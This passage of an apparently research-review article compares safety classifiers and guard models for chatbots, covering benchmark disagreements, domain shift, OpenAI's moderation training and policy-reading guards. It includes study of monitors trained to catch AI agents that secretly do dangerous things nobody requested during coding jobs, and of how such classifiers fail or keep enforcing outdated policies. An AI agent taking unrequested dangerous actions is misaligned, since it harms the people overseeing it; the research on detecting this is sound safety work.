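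On ToxicChat, the threshold explains much less. Llama Guard 3 has an AUPRC of 57.9% there, compared with 89.8% for Qwen3Guard. One possible reason is that ToxicChat labels jailbreak attempts as toxic, even when the message contains nothing that Llama Guard's categories cover.

Classifiers can rank differently on two test sets that measure the same mistake. XSTest and PHTest both contain harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard has the best F1 on XSTest but wrongly flags 23% of the PHTest prompts, compared with 5% for Llama Guard 3. LLaDA-Guard has the highest average F1 across all the study's labelled sets, but it leads WildGuard by less than 0.1 points.

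### Missing categories and home advantage

The order of models can change even on measures that depend on neither the threshold nor the share of harmful items. *HoloAegis* (2026) reports ROC AUC for models tested on the same items. WildGuard reached 0.96 on ToxicChat and 0.98 on XSTest, but only 0.79 on HarmBench, a set for testing whether chatbots refuse harmful requests. ShieldGemma 2B scored 0.86, 0.80 and 0.34 on the same three sets. An AUC of 0.34 means it usually scored a harmful item lower than a harmless one. *HoloAegis* attributes this to harms outside ShieldGemma's categories, such as phishing, copyright violations and psychological manipulation.

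A single model's error rates also vary across benchmarks. The guard model in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which checks chatbot answers, missed 19% of the harmful answers in BeaverTails and flagged 18% of the harmless ones. On the XSTest answers, both rates were about 6%.

Guard models tend to do well on test sets from their own developers. In the scores that Zaratiana and colleagues list for seven models, WildGuard ties for first place on WildGuardTest but comes fifth on Aegis 2.0. NVIDIA's NemoGuard comes first on Aegis 2.0, which NVIDIA also made, and fifth on WildGuardTest. Zaratiana and colleagues may not have run all the older models themselves, so these scores are less reliable than those in the table.

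Markov and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared OpenAI's classifier with Perspective. OpenAI's classifier had the higher AUPRC for hate on OpenAI's own dataset (0.80 against 0.69), and Perspective had the higher AUPRC for toxicity on Jigsaw's comments (0.98 against 0.93). The second comparison is only approximate, because OpenAI's categories don't include toxicity. But on posts from a white supremacist forum, which neither company had labelled, OpenAI's classifier scored slightly higher (0.91 against 0.88).

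Scores from different papers are much harder to compare. Lek and colleagues report an F1 of 69.8% for Llama Guard 4 on BeaverTails, as does *RealGuard* (2026). But on SafeRLHF, another set of chatbot answers, Lek and colleagues report 87.6% and *RealGuard* reports 43.7%, probably because the two papers selected or labelled the items differently.

Qwen3Guard further complicates comparison because it has a third label, "controversial", which the tester must count as either safe or unsafe. Lek and colleagues give its 4B version an F1 of 68.3% on OpenAI's set, five points below Llama Guard 4. *Exstill* (2026), which reports each model in its best mode, gives it 80.8%, seven points above Llama Guard 4. The choice of mode alone may reverse the ranking of the two models.

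### Training on one set and testing on another

Comparisons of released guard models can't isolate the effect of training data, because the models also differ in size and method. Training the same kind of classifier on different datasets is a more controlled test. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) does this with HERALD, a small classifier that uses a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. HERALD finds a direction at each layer that separates harmful prompts from safe ones, then classifies a new prompt by how its position along these directions changes from layer to layer.

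The researchers trained HERALD on either Aegis or HarmBench alone, then tested it on other datasets. The table shows how much lower its macro F1 was than when it was trained on WildGuardMix.

| Training set and test set | Llama 3.1 8B (points) | Mistral 7B (points) | OLMo2 7B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, tested on HarmBench | 12.7 | 12.7 | 8.8 |
| Aegis, tested on XSTest | 9.9 | 10.8 | 8.5 |
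| HarmBench, tested on Aegis | 4.2 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| HarmBench, tested on WildGuardMix | 6.2 | 5.9 | 2.0 |

Mohammad and Bayazıt describe these as drops of 4 to 8 points, but only four of the twelve are in that range. The average drop is 7.5 points and the largest is 12.7. The reference scores are also a poor baseline, because only the last row compares transfer with training and testing on the same collection. In the other rows, the reference classifier was also tested on a different collection from the one it was trained on, WildGuardMix. Those rows therefore measure how much worse Aegis or HarmBench is than WildGuardMix as training data. HERALD still had a higher F1 than the two simpler activation-based methods in all twelve tests.

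*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) trained similar classifiers on WildGuardMix. On ToxicChat, the classifiers had high recall but low precision at the usual threshold of 0.5, as expected from prevalence shift, since few ToxicChat messages are toxic.

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) held out one dataset at a time. They pooled small samples from the others, averaged a language model's activations separately over the acceptable and the violating texts, and scored the held-out texts by their position along the line between the two averages. The pool contained seven safety datasets and four about professional or legal rules. The table compares this method's AUC on five safety datasets with that of a word-based classifier tested in the same way.

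| Test set | Activations, trained on other sets | Words, trained on other sets | Activations, trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| WildGuard | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| BeaverTails | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Across all eleven datasets, the activation-based method averaged 0.73 on sets it had not seen and 0.85 when it had examples from the same set. The word-based classifier also averaged 0.73 on unseen sets, so familiar vocabulary could account for much of the transfer. Transfer between the safety datasets and the rule-based ones was no better than chance.

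Thresholds transferred even worse than rankings. With a threshold set on other datasets, the false-positive rate rose to between 77% and 94%. The method uses a small language model and only about 100 to 160 labelled pairs, so these figures don't apply to large guard models. But Lek and colleagues' results for ShieldGemma suggest that large models can have the same problem with thresholds.

### Rewriting benchmark items into other domains

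Existing test sets differ in many ways at once. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) tried to change only the subject matter. They had GPT-4o adapt the items of four benchmarks to finance, social media, chemical engineering or sport while keeping the original intent. Another language model rated the quality of the harmful rewrites, and the average rating was at least 3.5 out of 5 for every benchmark and domain. Five chatbots answered the original and rewritten items, and each benchmark's usual classifier scored the answers.

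Perspective flagged fewer answers to RealToxicityPrompts in all four domains. For Mistral 7B, the share of toxic prompts that led to a flagged answer fell from 5.9% (about 13 answers) to 0.9% (two) in the finance version. Gugg and colleagues conclude that specialised vocabulary can easily cause errors in current classifiers.

The experiment can't establish that, because the classifiers scored the chatbots' answers, not the rewritten items. A prompt about bond yields may simply lead to a less offensive answer than one full of swearing. On HarmBench, Mistral's rate of harmful answers fell from 89% to 15% in the finance version, which looks more like a change in the requests or the answers than a sudden failure of the classifier. Human annotators would have to label both sets of answers to separate these explanations. The paper also reports that rewriting neutral statements about finance made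 harmful classifications more common, but its tables show that they fell to zero.

Asking the chatbots to summarise the items instead of responding to them had a clearer effect. For hateful statements from ToxiGen, the share of Mistral's outputs that a toxicity classifier flagged rose from 1.4% to 34.3%. A faithful summary of a hateful statement has to convey the hate, so the classifier may have flagged content that the chatbot only relayed from the original statement.

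The study also ran all four benchmarks' classifiers on every answer. Perspective and HarmBench's own classifier had a Cohen's kappa of 0.006 on HarmBench, which is almost no agreement beyond chance. This is less alarming given that HarmBench's classifier detects whether an answer carries out a harmful request, while Perspective detects whether it is rude. The two toxicity classifiers agreed more on RealToxicityPrompts, with a kappa of 0.33.

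### How OpenAI adapted a classifier to its traffic

Markov and colleagues describe how OpenAI built its early moderation model, which had to work on messages to and from OpenAI's language models before the company had many labelled examples of such messages. The messages were usually much longer than the texts in public datasets, and they often contained several worked examples of a task, which are rare in tweets and Wikipedia comments.

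Harmful messages were also rare. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. Raters would have to read about 250,000 random prompts to find 100 about self-harm.

The researchers wrote rules defining five main categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and three severe subcategories. The rules also covered acceptable cases, such as quoting hate speech to comment on it. Raters and auditors met regularly to discuss borderline examples.

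The first training set held about 90,000 texts from academic datasets and web pages. Where public examples were scarce, GPT-3 generated some from templates that specified details such as the narrator's age and the type of text. The team later added 69,000 curated synthetic texts, partly to correct shortcuts the model had learned. An early model had rated "black women." as hateful, so the new texts applied the same negative descriptions to groups of people in one version and to objects such as a "black blanket" in the other.

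**Domain-adversarial training.** This is the method of making the two domains look alike to the model, which the theory section described. OpenAI's version has three parts. One turns a text into a list of numbers, another uses the numbers to predict the harm categories, and a third, the critic, gives each text a score that should differ between public text and production messages. The training objective is

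total loss = classification loss + 0.01 × |average critic score on public text − average critic score on production messages|

The critic learns to make the difference as large as possible, while the rest of the model learns to keep the total loss small. Limiting the size of the critic's weights stops it from inflating the difference just by scaling up its scores. The researchers used 100,000 production messages, which need no harm labels for this step.

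The team then used active learning to choose which production messages people should label. They picked some at random, some that the current model scored high for a category, and some that it scored near 0.5, where it was least certain. After each round of labelling, they retrained the model and used it to choose the next batch.

In a test of three rounds, about 40% of the messages chosen this way were harmful, compared with 3.4% of random ones. The share about self-harm rose from 0.09% to 1.85%. With the same twentyfold increase from a base rate of 0.04%, raters looking for 100 messages about self-harm would need to read about 12,000 messages instead of 250,000.

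The next table shows the AUPRC on production messages with and without domain-adversarial training. The last two columns also include the synthetic texts and 60,000 labelled production messages.

| Category | Public text | Public text, adversarial | With production labels | With production labels, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Hate | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
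| Harassment | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Self-harm | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Average of all eight categories | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Domain-adversarial training raised the average by 15 points when the only labelled data was public text, but by less than two points once the model had labelled production data, and it slightly lowered the score for hate. Markov and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't find one representation that suited both domains, which is the risk described in Zhao and colleagues' proof. Without adversarial training, adding labelled production data to the public and synthetic text raised the average by about 25 points.

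The production labels probably helped because they came from the right kind of message and followed OpenAI's definitions, whereas some of the academic datasets followed other rules. The experiment doesn't separate covariate shift from concept shift any better than ToxicChat did.

Public data could also introduce errors. During testing, Markov and colleagues found that their model gave high hate scores to texts containing "#". Many of its hateful training examples were tweets, so it had apparently learned to associate hashtags with hate. They recommend public data for starting a project but warn that it can hurt the model later, when enough labelled production data is available.

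Adapting to one service doesn't guarantee good results on another. OpenAI's tool missed most of the toxic messages in ToxicChat in 2023, even though its training data had included OpenAI's own traffic. The traffic in Markov and colleagues' experiments predates ChatGPT, and OpenAI's categories don't cover jailbreak attempts. Like any method that oversamples suspicious messages, active learning also tends to miss new kinds of harm, which only its random sample can catch.

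### When training on one task helps another

Newer classifiers are often general language models that take the question as part of the prompt, so a model trained on one question can be given a different one. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3 models to answer a classification question with a single 0 or 1, then gave them a new question about a different kind of text.

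One training set contained 50,000 machine-written conversations, labeled by whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack. The test used records of AI agents doing coding jobs, and the model had to detect whether the agent had also done something dangerous that nobody had requested. Training on the conversations gave 75% of the improvement that came from training on agent records. Chemical-weapons conversations and film reviews helped less. When only some agent records were available, adding cyberattack conversations kept helping even at 14 conversations per record.

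This is encouraging for developers who have few labels from their own service, because both the texts and the question had changed. But the questions were closely related. A request for help with an attack has more in common with an agent's sabotage than a rude comment has with a polite request for a phishing email. All the main results also come from one family of models.

Martin and Roger also found two ways in which training made the models worse at following a prompt:

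- In "overflowing", the model applied too broad a boundary. After training on cyberattacks, it flagged chemical harms and misinformation even though the prompt asked only about cyberattacks.
- In "sticking", the model kept answering the old question. When asked "Is the user French?" about conversations like those in its training data, it tended to say yes if the user wanted help with a cyberattack. It had answered correctly before the training.

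Sticking appeared when the question changed but the texts stayed similar. The same situation arises when a chatbot operator rewrites a policy, because users keep sending the same kinds of messages. A guard model trained heavily under the old policy might keep enforcing it.

Further training on ordinary instructions largely removed both problems but slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. A classification example contributes one token to the training loss, while an ordinary answer averaged about 4,000, so the ordinary answers dominated the loss when the two kinds of data were mixed. Martin and Roger therefore did all the classification training first. The benefit of 3,000 classification examples lasted through later training on 200,000 instruction examples, or about 800 million tokens. Giving the classification examples more weight in a mixed set also worked.

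### Guard models that read a policy

Guard models that read an operator's written policy can adapt to a new definition of harm without retraining, but only if their verdicts depend on that policy.

Policy-reading models show no clear advantage on ordinary test sets. *Exstill* tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which reasons about a supplied policy before giving a verdict. The model's F1 was 78.5% on OpenAI's set and 85.4% on WildGuardTest, ahead of Llama Guard 4 on both but behind the much smaller Qwen3Guard 4B, which had 80.8% and 89.2%. In *Iris Content Guard* (2026), three recent general-purpose models also had higher average scores than gpt-oss-safeguard across six test sets.

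These comparisons don't test the main benefit of a written policy. *Exstill* used one policy for every dataset, although each dataset's raters followed their own rules. A fairer test would give the model the rules behind each dataset and measure whether it made fewer errors.

Sadhu and colleagues tested directly whether a model's verdicts depend on the rule it is given, using cases about data protection, finance and other regulated fields. Latent Policy Guard, a model built to follow a supplied policy, identified the relevant clause 91% to 95% of the time. But when they replaced the clause with one that permitted the same conduct, the model's verdict changed in only 7.1% of cases, so it could identify the rule without applying it.

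They then built sets of four cases that no model could solve from the rule or the facts alone. For example, one rule might require a company to delete records within 90 days and another to keep them for at least 90 days. A company that deletes records after 30 days breaks only the second rule, and one that keeps them for 400 days breaks only the first. Random guessing gets all four right 6.25% of the time.

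| Classifier | AUC | All four cases right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Policy Guard | 0.54 | 1.0 |
| General language model, immediate answer | 0.51 | 0.0 |
| Same model, reasoning first | 0.85 | 74.4 |

The reasoning result comes from only 40 sets and one prompt, so the true success rate could be from 59% to 85%, but the difference is still far too large to be chance. Step-by-step reasoning helps with these cases because they require comparing numbers, which many chat policies don't. Sadhu and colleagues didn't test gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons before it answers.

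There is less evidence from chat, but it supports the same conclusion for models that answer immediately. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on 1,391 dialogues with AI companions. The model's detection score was 73.1% with its own categories and 73.0% with a policy written for such dialogues. A guard model trained on other companion dialogues scored only slightly higher, at 73.5%, so these dialogues may just be hard to judge.

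Training can help a guard model handle unfamiliar input formats. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 1,000 safety cases as single prompts, answers, longer conversations and records of one or several agents, then trained a small guard model to treat all versions of a case alike. The model's average F1 rose by 45 points on three benchmarks in other formats, including messages with a policy attached. A gain that large means the original model did very poorly on those formats, with an average F1 of 55% at most.

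The gain isn't good evidence that the model learned to apply policies. On DynaBench, one of the three benchmarks, Sadhu and colleagues found that a classifier using only the words of the case, without the policy, reached an AUC of 0.98. An operator can test this better by reversing one rule in the policy and checking, on a few hundred of its own messages, whether the verdicts that depend on that rule change.
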